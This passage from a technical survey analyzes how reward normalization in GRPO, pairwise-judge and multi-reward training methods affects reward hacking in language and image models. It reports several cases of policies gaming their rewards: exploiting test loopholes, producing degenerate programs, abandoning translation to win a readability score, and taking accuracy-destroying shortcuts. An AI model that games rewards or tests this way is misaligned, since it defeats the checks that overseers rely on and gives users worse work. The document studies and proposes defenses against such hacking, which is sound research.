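The judged win rates have some human support. Two of the PAR paper's authors rated 200 comparisons between a PAR-trained policy and reference answers, drawn from checkpoints throughout a run on HH-RLHF. They put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, the judge in these runs. On individual comparisons, the two raters agreed with each other 78% of the time and with the judge about 75% of the time. This supports the judge's average on ordinary answers but leaves it untested on badly hacked ones, because the sample contains no answers from policies trained on raw scores. Fu and colleagues note that they tested only dialogue data, on which the simpler DPO already works well, and that they do not know how fast the reward should rise and flatten.

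### Judges that read both answers

All the methods above compare separate scores. A pairwise judge instead reads the policy's answer and the reference together. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 judgments, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each answer with one reference takes at most 16 judgments, or 32 with both orders. However, *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, points out that the rewards then depend on which reference one happens to choose.

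Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, take the reference from the group itself. Their algorithm for creative writing, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares every answer with the reference. It writes criteria for the task and a critique, and then gives both answers a score from 0 to 10. An answer that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1, and every other answer gets −1.
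4. The algorithm discards the prompt if the results are too one-sided. In a group of 16, this means a split of 13 to 3 or worse.

The advantages don't need to be standardized, because wins and losses roughly balance over many random references, with a slightly negative balance because ties and the reference itself count as −1. Step 4 removes cases where the reference is so strong, weak or odd that the comparison gives little information about the other answers. Jia and colleagues considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the reference, but found that it would soon be too weak for an improving policy.

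In the earlier group of four answers, three honest ones score 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 and a hack scores 9.0. Suppose the judge ranks them in the same order. If the hack is the reference, all four advantages are −1 and the algorithm drops the prompt. Averaged over the other three references, the advantages are −1, −0.33 and +0.33 for the honest answers and +1 for the hack. These are exactly half the evenly spaced rank advantages from before, so a hack that fools the judge still gets the highest advantage.

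BRPO did much better than its baseline, which trained the same model, Qwen3-32B-Base, with GRPO and a conventional reward model. The baseline's answers degenerated early into largely unreadable text. Their average length was 1,872, against 1,292 for BRPO, and passages explaining or praising the answer averaged 417, against 58. On 211 writing requests, a separate reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on preferences for this test set gave the baseline 2.83 and BRPO 3.84. The public benchmark WritingBench scored the baseline higher, at 8.87 against 8.29, so its scorer apparently rewarded the same hack.

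When training started from a supervised writing model, the two methods were closer. Human raters compared 166 pairs of answers and preferred BRPO in 28, the baseline in 18 and neither in 120. This difference could easily be chance. BRPO's large advantage thus comes from one setting in which the baseline broke down.

The judge was less accurate than the reward model it replaced. It chose the preferred answer in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the reward model, and it also scored lower on three other test sets, so better overall accuracy cannot explain the result. But accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of resistance to unusual answers, and a judge that writes a critique before scoring may detect gibberish that a conventional reward model misses. The experiment also replaced GRPO's standardized scores with values of +1 and −1 and added the filter. Jia and colleagues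 do not report running BRPO on the conventional reward model's scores, which would have shown how much the comparison contributes by itself.

### Where the reference comes from and how good it should be

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, use a fixed reference answer for each prompt. The reference is the best of n answers from the supervised model, as chosen by a conventional reward model. During PPO, the judge estimates the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference, once in each order, and the reward is the average of the two estimates. An answer identical to the reference therefore gets exactly 0.5, even if the judge favors the first or second position.

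On a 70-billion-parameter model, this method, called Pairwise-RL, raised the overall score on an internal test from 50.9 with standard PPO to 52.3. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 52.1 to 55.1, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 47.4 to 45.9. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking, but they do not measure hacking directly, such as by plotting the training reward against an independent judgment.

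They also credit more accurate judgments for some of the gains. Their judge chose the preferred answer in 69.5% of internal test pairs, against 65.8% for the conventional reward model, and in 74.4% against 70.9% on unfamiliar prompts. Their critic also read the reference answer, which made a clear difference in a separate test on a smaller model. The comparison with PPO thus combines the effects of a new form of reward, a more accurate judge and a better-informed critic.

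The same smaller model allowed them to vary the quality of the reference:

| Reference | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 answers | 40.1 |
| A single random answer | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better references helped up to n = 30. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model's top scores become unreliable beyond this point, which would be the usual failure of best-of-n, here affecting the choice of reference. They attribute the poor result for a single random answer to its uneven quality, which makes a win mean something different on each prompt. The differences are small, though, and could partly reflect variation between runs.

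*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the reference as the policy improves. Each writing task comes with answers from the initial policy and from four stronger language models, sorted by quality. The weakest answer is the first reference, and each time the policy wins, the next stronger answer becomes the reference for that task. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The judge, Qwen-Plus, is always given the policy's answer second. Judges tend to favor the first answer, so this order deliberately puts the policy at a disadvantage. Using only one order also avoids a second judgment.

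A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.17 before reinforcement learning to 84.49 after training with the changing references. The same training without any schedule reached 83.41. Replacing the judge with DeepSeek-V3 gave 84.30, so the gain does not depend on one particular judge. The benchmarks also use different judges from the one in training. These figures do not show whether the policy would have started hacking the reward in a longer run.

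If the reference answer is too good, the policy rarely wins and has little to learn from. When Lei and colleagues used the best available answer to every task as a fixed reference, the model's WritingBench score fell from 83.71 before training to 82.51. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training research agents, describes an even clearer case. A judge first graded each report on its own, and about half of the grades were close to the maximum. When the judge instead compared each report with one by a stronger teacher model, the agent lost almost every time, so this signal was useless too. To avoid comparisons that the policy almost always wins or loses, Zhang and colleagues choose reference answers of middling quality, 3 on a scale of 5, and remove tasks on which the policy already wins reliably. A graded win probability would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the PAR curve is also almost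 flat far below the reference.

Lei and colleagues also come closest to testing pairwise judgment by itself. Pairwise rewards with fixed references from Qwen-Plus led to a WritingBench score of 86.98, compared with 84.50 when a language-model judge graded each answer alone. The pairwise judge could see a strong answer to the same task, but this explains little of the gain, because the score was still 86.80 when the references came from the initial policy. The gain may instead come from a judge noticing more when it has two answers to compare.

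PAR tests the comparative form more cleanly because it uses the same reward model as the raw-score run, and that model scores each answer separately. Xu and colleagues give the corresponding formula for their setting, the sigmoid of the difference between two pointwise scores, but their reported comparison with PPO uses only the pairwise judge. A run with that formula would have shown how much of their gain came from the form of the reward and how much came from the judge.

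## Advantages measured against the group average: GRPO

GRPO uses the group's average reward as the reference for each answer in the group. This requires no extra samples, and unlike PAR's references, the average rises as the policy improves. Every GRPO reward is therefore a comparison, but this normalization does not by itself protect against reward hacking. Subtracting the mean leaves the training objective unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation does change it, but not in a way that disfavors hacks.

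### Subtracting the mean

Suppose the training algorithm subtracts from an answer's reward a number b that does not depend on that answer. On average, this adds the following term to the update, where the sums run over all possible answers y:

−b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = −b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0

The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the network's parameters, so the baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

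The group mean does depend on the answer, because it includes the answer's own reward. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, derives the consequence: the average update shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, and nothing else changes. The factor comes from a simple identity:

rᵢ − mean of the group = (1 − 1/G) · (rᵢ − mean of the other answers)

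In the earlier group with scores of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 9.0, the hack scores 6.8 points above the average of the other three answers. It scores 5.1 points above the group mean, which is exactly three quarters of 6.8.

As long as an answer's reward does not depend on the other answers, GRPO without division by the standard deviation has the same objective as training on raw scores. A hack that scores higher than honest answers still becomes more common, even though rewards are compared within the group. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the update as a sum over pairs of answers that uses only the differences between their rewards, and the average update still points toward a higher expected reward.

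Subtracting the mean also removes any signal about what all the answers have in common, including any passage they share. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an opening passage that is identical in every answer of a group. The advantages sum to zero, so if all answers have equal weight, the updates to this passage's probability cancel. Training would therefore make a flattering first sentence that every answer shares neither more nor less likely. The updates don't cancel in versions of GRPO that weight answers by length.

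### Dividing by the standard deviation

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive what GRPO maximizes when it also divides by the standard deviation. They ignore clipping and look for a stationary policy, one that further training would leave unchanged. Let P(y) be the average standardized advantage of answer y when the other members of its group come from the current policy. Training weighs P(y) against a KL penalty of strength β. At a stationary policy, moving probability from one answer to another cannot improve this balance, which leads to

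π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − P(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. (The original formula also subtracts the policy's average of P, but this average is zero because the advantages in each group sum to zero.) Under raw scores, by contrast, the factor multiplying π₀(y) is exp(r(y)/β), up to rescaling.

Vojnovic and Yun give β = 0.04 as the default in a popular training library. At that setting, an answer with an average advantage of 0.02 ends up at twice its starting probability, and one with an average advantage of 0.036 ends up at ten times. No answer can keep an average advantage of 0.04 or more, so a high-scoring hack continues to spread until it is so common that it scores barely above its group's average.

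The group size determines how much an answer's margin over the others matters. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the other −1, so P(y) is the probability of outscoring another sample minus the probability of being outscored. This makes GRPO with groups of two a win-rate method. In very large groups, P(y) is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards.

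Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, an honest one and a hack, and the reward model always scores the hack higher. With β = 0.04, Vojnovic and Yun's bounds imply that the stationary policy chooses the hack at least 96% of the time with groups of two and at least 99.8% of the time with very large groups. These figures hold no matter how small the hack's lead is or how rare the hack was at first, as long as the starting policy could produce it. With raw scores and the same β, a lead of 0.001 points would raise the odds of the hack by only 2.5%.

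In large groups, dividing rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty's coefficient, β, by that standard deviation. As the policy settles on one kind of answer, the spread of its rewards shrinks, so the penalty becomes much weaker relative to the reward.

The original form of GRPO's penalty has another weakness. Vojnovic and Yun show that near a stationary policy, it acts like the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. This swapped divergence barely depends on how rare a hack was in the starting model's answers. Suppose the policy moves half its probability to a hack that the starting model produced once in a million answers. The usual divergence is then 6.2, and the swapped one is 0.69. If the hack had appeared once in a hundred answers, the values would be 1.6 and 0.64.

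Multiplying the penalty by the ratio of new to old probabilities restores the usual KL divergence. If developers also stop dividing by the standard deviation, the objective is again the average reward minus an ordinary KL penalty. According to Fontana and colleagues' overview of GRPO variants, the version for the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 makes both changes.

Many reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty. Fontana and colleagues prove that, in this case, multiplying all rewards by the same number has practically no effect. The usual optimizer, AdamW, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels the multiplier. Dividing by the standard deviation still matters because the divisor differs between prompts, which changes how much each prompt counts.

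### Pass/fail rewards

The reweighting is easiest to see when a test gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. If a share p of the group passes, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantages are then

success: √((1 − p)/p)  failure: −√(p/(1 − p))

Youssef Mroueh derived these formulas in 2025, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) note in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. For a group of eight, they give:

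| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If a coding problem is too hard for the policy, the only answer that passes may be one that tricks the test. When one answer in a group of eight does this, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for that group size. Once seven of the eight answers use the trick, each gets only +0.38, while the one honest failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces the hack most strongly when it is new and penalizes honest attempts most strongly when few remain. Subtracting the mean without standardizing weakens this effect, giving a lone success 1.75 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times after standardization.

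*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that, for pass/fail rewards, GRPO approximately maximizes the average over prompts of arcsin(√p), where p is now the policy's probability of passing. The slope of this function is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), which is 1 at p = 50% but about 5 at 1% and at 99%. A small improvement therefore raises the objective most on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always passes. But the function rises all the way to p = 100%, so a policy that passes every test is optimal whether it solves the problems or exploits flaws in the tests. These differences in slope matter only when improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another.

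### Rare successes: skill, luck or a hack

Researchers disagree about whether rare successes deserve more weight or less. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that rare successes deserve more. Groups in which all answers pass or all fail contribute nothing to the update, so the analysis considers only mixed groups. In those groups, the observed success rate tends to be closer to one half than the true rate is. For example, if the policy passes 10% of the time and the group size is eight, mixed groups have an average success rate of 17.6%. A success then gets an average advantage of 0.82 instead of 0.90, before any division by the standard deviation. On easy prompts, successes get too large an advantage instead.

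This is consistent with the result that mean subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. That result averages over all groups, including those with no signal, while the bias appears only when those groups are excluded. Yang and colleagues nevertheless use the bias to motivate a correction that strengthens the advantages on hard prompts and weakens them on easy ones. The correction improved results on five mathematics benchmarks in their experiments.

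In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang and colleagues want to remove the extra weight on rare successes because some of them are lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing produces four correct answers on average in a group of 16. If only one answer is correct, the group has done worse than chance, yet that answer gets an advantage of +3.87. If the policy can work out the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, only 31% of its correct answers come from reasoning. Reasoned and lucky answers get the same reward, so training reinforces both equally.

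The researchers also classify 56% of the problems in a common mathematics training set as guessable because their answers are small integers, simple fractions or similar. That seems overstated, since a random guess of the right type would be correct on only about 1.5% of all problems in the set, based on the hit rates they list.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage c and every failure −c · n₊/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of successes and failures. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and tested it on four benchmarks with few possible answers and four with open answers:

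| Method | Few possible answers | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.5% | 30.0% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO) | 38.6% | 29.9% |
| DAPO | 42.8% | 29.7% |
| SignBalance | 43.1% | 30.1% |

The gain appears where guessing is easy, as the theory predicts. But DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does almost as well even though it still divides by the standard deviation, so lucky guesses may not be the main reason for GRPO's lower score. SignBalance also offers no protection once a hack has spread. If 15 of 16 answers pass by cheating, each gets +c and the one honest answer, which fails, gets −15c.

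The proposals conflict. A rare success on a hard prompt may be a breakthrough worth reinforcing, a lucky guess, or the first appearance of a hack, and a pass/fail reward is the same in all three cases.

GRPO's clipping, inherited from PPO, does not resolve this either, because it does not limit the size of the advantage. The first update on a batch therefore applies a rare success's advantage in full. Fontana and colleagues add that AdamW's momentum can carry the policy past the clipping limit when training makes several updates on one batch.

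### When rewards barely differ

With graded rewards, standardization can turn tiny differences into full-size advantages. In the earlier group, a lead of 0.01 points produced an advantage of +1.73. Such differences are often noise. Random errors favor different answers each time and cancel out over many groups, but systematic errors always push in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for oversaturated colors. On a prompt where the quality of the pictures varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the bonus raises a picture's advantage by only about 0.05. On a prompt where all the pictures are equally good and half are oversaturated, the same bonus gives the oversaturated pictures an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives the flaw the most influence on prompts where nothing else distinguishes the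 answers. Such prompts presumably become more common as training makes the policy's answers more alike.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, point to this amplification as a cause of reward hacking in image generators, because reward models often give similar pictures nearly identical scores. They tested leaving out the standard deviation as a remedy. In one experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps to render text correctly, using a text-recognition program as the reward. They measured picture quality with HPSv3 (a model of human preference) and a separate aesthetic score.

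| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 4.67 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 4.88 | 19.37 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 5.08 | 21.32 |

Leaving out the standard deviation barely reduced text accuracy and prevented about half of the loss in the aesthetic score, but only 13% of the loss in HPSv3. In a second experiment, which rewarded pictures for containing the right objects in the right number and position, it prevented only 6% of the HPSv3 loss. Amplifying small gaps therefore explains only part of the hacking. A KL penalty prevented the rest, but the policy learned the task more slowly.

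### What GRPO runs show

Fu and colleagues give the clearest comparison of GRPO with other algorithms. They trained four base models on the HH-RLHF preference data using GRPO, PPO and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which has a critic like PPO but does not clip its updates. They measured win rates against the supervised starting model, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

| Base model | A2C on raw scores | GRPO on raw scores | GRPO with PAR | GRPO's learning rate relative to A2C's |
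|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking, then collapse to a win rate of 0.40 | Stable, mild divergence late in training | About the same | 6.7 times |
| Gemma2-9B | Probable hacking, then collapse to zero | Mild hacking late in training | Mild hacking late in training | 2 times |
| Llama3.1-8B | Stable | Win rate falls from about 0.68 to 0.52 | Ends near 0.62 | 20 times |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable, little improvement | Rises to about 0.84 | Rises to about 0.81 | 40 times |

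The Llama run clearly shows reward hacking under GRPO. From about step 1,700 to step 4,200, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. PAR reduced the decline but did not prevent it, which fits the earlier observation that standardization largely undoes the effect of a bounded reward. DPO, which has no reward to exploit during training, ended with a win rate near 0.74 and a lower proxy reward.

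None of the GRPO runs collapsed, but two of the A2C runs on raw scores did. In the smaller Gemma model's A2C run, the proxy reward rose from 4.5 to 5.5 as the win rate fell, then dropped to about 1.7. PAR prevented this collapse and kept the win rate near 0.74. GRPO has no critic that extreme rewards could destabilize, so it seems to avoid this kind of collapse even without PAR. This benefit is separate from resistance to hacking, which the Llama run lacked.

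However, the algorithms are hard to rank because their learning rates differed. Llama hacked the reward under GRPO but not under A2C, where the learning rate was 20 times lower and the policy may not have moved far enough. Training length also differed for the smaller Gemma model, which trained for 0.2 epochs with GRPO and 0.5 with A2C. Comparisons between PAR and raw scores under the same algorithm are more reliable. With 256 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so PAR's 10-point lead on Llama is probably real, while its 3-point deficit on Qwen could be chance.

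Models trained with GRPO can also learn to exploit rewards that come from a program. *ProRetrieval* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to write small programs that combine different kinds of search. On an e-commerce task, GRPO's performance peaked at 0.809 after 300 steps, declined after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200. The model had found degenerate programs that were syntactically valid but exploited loopholes in the reward. DAPO reached almost the same peak, 0.808, and remained stable. On an email task, neither algorithm had problems.

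*ProRetrieval* credits DAPO's stability partly to its sampling, which keeps the answers diverse, and partly to its asymmetric clipping, which supposedly limits positive updates. The clipping explanation is doubtful, because DAPO's upper limit is looser than its lower one, which leaves more room to reinforce an answer. Normalization cannot explain the difference either, since DAPO standardizes rewards in the same way.

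The main experiments in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) use RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. When the researchers switched to GRPO with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model also began to exploit a planted loophole, and its reward rose.

### Adding a second score

Group normalization only rearranges the scores it receives, so it cannot supply missing information about quality. STAR-GRPO adds that information with the second score that Tian and colleagues give each answer, and uses it to protect the group's baseline from inflated rewards. The method works as follows:

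1. Each answer gets a training score and a second score, the anchor.
2. The more the training score exceeds the anchor score, the lower the answer's reliability, a number between 0 and 1. In the researchers' medical experiment, reliability is 1 up to an excess of about 0.16, then falls to 0.49 at an excess of 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.3.
3. The algorithm computes the group's baseline as a weighted center of the rewards, in which unreliable answers count less and outliers have limited influence. It uses one scale for the whole batch instead of a separate standard deviation for each group.
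4. An answer's reliability caps the size of its advantage. The algorithm also multiplies all advantages in a group by the group's average reliability, so that a group full of doubtful answers has little effect.

Applying reliability before normalization matters. Suppose three honest answers have equal scores and a hack scores far higher but has a reliability of only 0.01. If the algorithm standardizes first and then multiplies by reliability, the hack's advantage falls to 0.02, but the honest answers' advantages stay at −0.58. Using a weighted mean and weighted standard deviation works better, giving +0.17 for the hack and −0.06 for the honest answers. The hack still has more influence than its reliability warrants, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the hack's weight. With STAR-GRPO, the hack's advantage is at most 0.01 and the honest answers' advantages stay within about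 0.003 of zero.

The first experiment used a technical loophole. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote answers, and the reward model received their token numbers directly. The two models number their tokens differently, so the reward model scored a different text from the one a user would read. Under ordinary GRPO, this score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and the answers had reached the limit of 2,048 tokens by step 235. With STAR-GRPO, the score for the properly converted text rose from 3.12 to 4.90, while the exploitable score ended at −0.57. But STAR-GRPO was also maximizing the score for the converted text, so most of the improvement may come from closing the loophole. The weights changed little, since the average reliability never fell below 0.98.

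The medical experiment is more informative because both methods maximized the same flawed reward. GPT-4o-mini graded answers by a list of criteria, and STAR-GRPO also used an anchor, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which graded without the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results but was not used in training. The policy, Qwen3-4B, generated 16 answers per prompt.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
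| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited in training but not by the independent judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO achieved a better independent score and a lower training score than GRPO, as one would expect if it reduced hacking. But its training score still exceeded the independent one by 0.23, compared with 0.29 under GRPO, so most of the gap remained. STAR-GRPO also replaced each group's standard deviation with a batch-wide scale, which may account for some of the gain. The anchor also has a basic limit. Tian and colleagues prove that no test based on the difference between the two scores can detect a hack that raises both by the same amount.

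GARDO, He and colleagues' method for image generators, also checks for disagreement between scorers, but it compares rankings within the training batch. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch that the picture outscores on the training reward. It then subtracts the picture's average share under two other models, an aesthetic scorer and ImageReward, which is trained on human preferences. A picture that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 25% on average under the other models gets a value of 0.70. Shares can be compared even though the three scorers use different scales.

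This comparison only selects the most suspicious pictures, about 10% of the batch, to receive the KL penalty. The reward is still the training score with GRPO's normalization. GARDO also occasionally resets the penalty's reference to the current policy and strengthens the advantage of good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. Because the comparison uses shares of the batch, it can identify pictures that are more suspicious than others but not a general drift. Apart from ties, its average over the batch is always zero, even if every picture contains the same hack.

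In the text-rendering experiment, GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.92 after 600 steps, about the same as GRPO. Its HPSv3 score was 9.75, slightly above that of the untrained model. After 1,400 steps, its accuracy had risen to 0.96, but its HPSv3 score had fallen to 9.51. In the experiment with objects and positions, GARDO matched GRPO's training score of 0.95 and kept HPSv3 at 9.27, compared with 6.73 for GRPO and 9.70 before training.

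## Group averages when several rewards are combined

Developers often want more than one thing from an answer, such as a translation that is both accurate and easy to read. They usually add the rewards and give GRPO the sum. One reward can then outweigh another because its scores vary more. An easy reward can also displace a hard one even if both use the same scale, and comparing answers within a group corrects neither problem.

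### The reward with the largest spread dominates

Suppose a policy writes four translations of a sentence, and two reward models score them for accuracy and readability.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.92 | +0.27 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | +0.13 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.22 | −0.79 | −0.98 |
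| D | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 | +1.58 | +0.26 |

The readability scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, about four times that of the accuracy scores. Under ordinary GRPO, the least accurate translation therefore gets the highest advantage and the most accurate one gets the lowest.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. With large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the rewards' sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. *FlowTTS-GRPO* reports the same effect in a 2026 experiment with a speech generator, where the reward with the larger spread improved faster until the researchers rescaled both.

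GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not cause this imbalance. As Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*, the division multiplies all advantages in a group by the same factor, so the rewards keep the relative weights they had in the sum. Training on the raw sum would favor readability just as much.

MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding:

A = Σₖ (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

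The last column of the table shows the result. Translation B, which is above average in accuracy and average in readability, now comes first. Translation D still gets a positive advantage, but a much smaller one. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GDPO*, uses the same first step. It can then weight the standardized rewards before adding them up. Finally, it standardizes the totals across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

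### What each order of operations loses

Summing the rewards before standardizing them hides which reward an answer earned. A correct but badly formatted answer and a wrong but well-formatted one can both score 1, and GRPO then gives them the same advantage. Standardizing the sum also hides how many rewards an answer earned. In a group of two where one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both. With GDPO, its advantage before the batch step is twice as large if it earns both.

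Normalizing each reward before combining them loses the size of the differences within each reward. If formatting scores range only from 0.98 to 1.00, they influence the update as much as correctness scores that range from 0 to 1. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which GDPO ranks a less correct answer higher because of a formatting reward that is already close to its maximum. They propose lowering a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum.

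The measured benefit of normalizing first varies between studies. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to call external tools, using one reward for correct calls and one for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached an accuracy of 32.8% and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format. In Hu and colleagues' coding tests, the average scores of GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 percentage points at three of four model sizes.

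Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, found that accuracy collapsed with GDPO when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with rewards for correctness and for staying within a length limit. Average accuracy was 39.0% with summed rewards, 38.8% with separate normalization and 13.4% with GDPO, which adds the batch step to separate normalization. The batch step therefore seems to have caused the failure in this setup, although Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it.

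### The translation test

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. They also varied the group size for Sarashina, a Japanese language model with 3 billion parameters. Before training, the model scored 0.66 on BLEURT and 0.70 on jReadability.

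| Group size | GRPO: readability | GRPO: BLEURT | MO-GRPO: readability | MO-GRPO: BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Comparing more answers made the hacking worse under GRPO, presumably because larger groups give a less noisy update toward the same flawed sum of rewards. MO-GRPO improved readability less but kept the improvement in quality.

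A Llama model trained with GRPO hacked the reward more drastically. It stopped translating and wrote simple English, which earned a readability score of 0.99 in one example. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, preferred this policy to the untrained model in only 35.6% of comparisons, against 68.8% for MO-GRPO. With a Qwen model, MO-GRPO won 88.8% of comparisons although its two training scores had barely changed, so the rewards do not explain the judge's preference.

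As a control, Ichihara and colleagues replaced the group's statistics with fixed ones, estimating the mean and variance of each reward once on older translation data and using those values throughout training. The policy did not hack the readability score under either this version or MO-GRPO, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. The hacking thus came from mismatched scales, and a developer could prevent it by dividing each reward by a suitable constant. Normalizing within the group is a convenient way to find the scale, especially since the statistics differ between types of text, but the protection comes from the scaling rather than the comparison within the group.

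In translation from English to Chinese, Llama's share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty to the reward for output in the wrong language also worked, lowering the share to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. The judged win rates were then close, at 71.5% and 74.0% respectively.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is not always desirable. Safety may matter more than style, and one reward model may be less reliable than another. If two rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can also leave the policy almost unchanged, as happened in a test that combined a reward model favoring long answers with a reward for matching a reference length.

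### When the easier reward wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study a failure that remains even when the rewards are on the same scale. They define a combined reward as exhibiting multi-reward hacking if every policy that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than some policy the combined reward ranks lower. The definition concerns only the combination, so each reward may still measure something people want.

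Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose a policy can choose between careful work and a shortcut. Careful work is correct 91% of the time, and 10% of its answers are both correct and brief. The shortcut is always brief but correct only 10% of the time. If every brief careful answer is also correct, careful work earns 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 on average, while the shortcut earns 0.10 + 1 = 1.10. Maximizing the sum therefore lowers accuracy from 91% to 10%.

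Li and colleagues prove that the expected GRPO update leads to the shortcut from any starting policy. The proof covers every way of combining the two rewards that treats them interchangeably and scores success on one above success on neither. The result also holds without division by the standard deviation, because the shortcut has the higher expected reward. The proof does not cover MO-GRPO. In simulations with the same 91% and 10%, MO-GRPO also ended at the shortcut, but when more answers could satisfy both rewards, the outcome depended on the starting policy.

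The main experiments trained Qwen models on difficult mathematics problems for 500 steps. The auxiliary reward went either to answers under 200 tokens or to negative final answers. Rewarding negative answers imitates a faulty grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 1,498 held-out problems. A problem counts as "solved" if at least one of four attempts was correct.

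| Training reward | Brevity: solved | Brevity: mean tokens | Negative answers: solved | Negative answers: share negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Sum, GRPO | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Sum, GRPO without the standard deviation | 21.2% | 9 | 3.9% | 100% |
| Both rewards, MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
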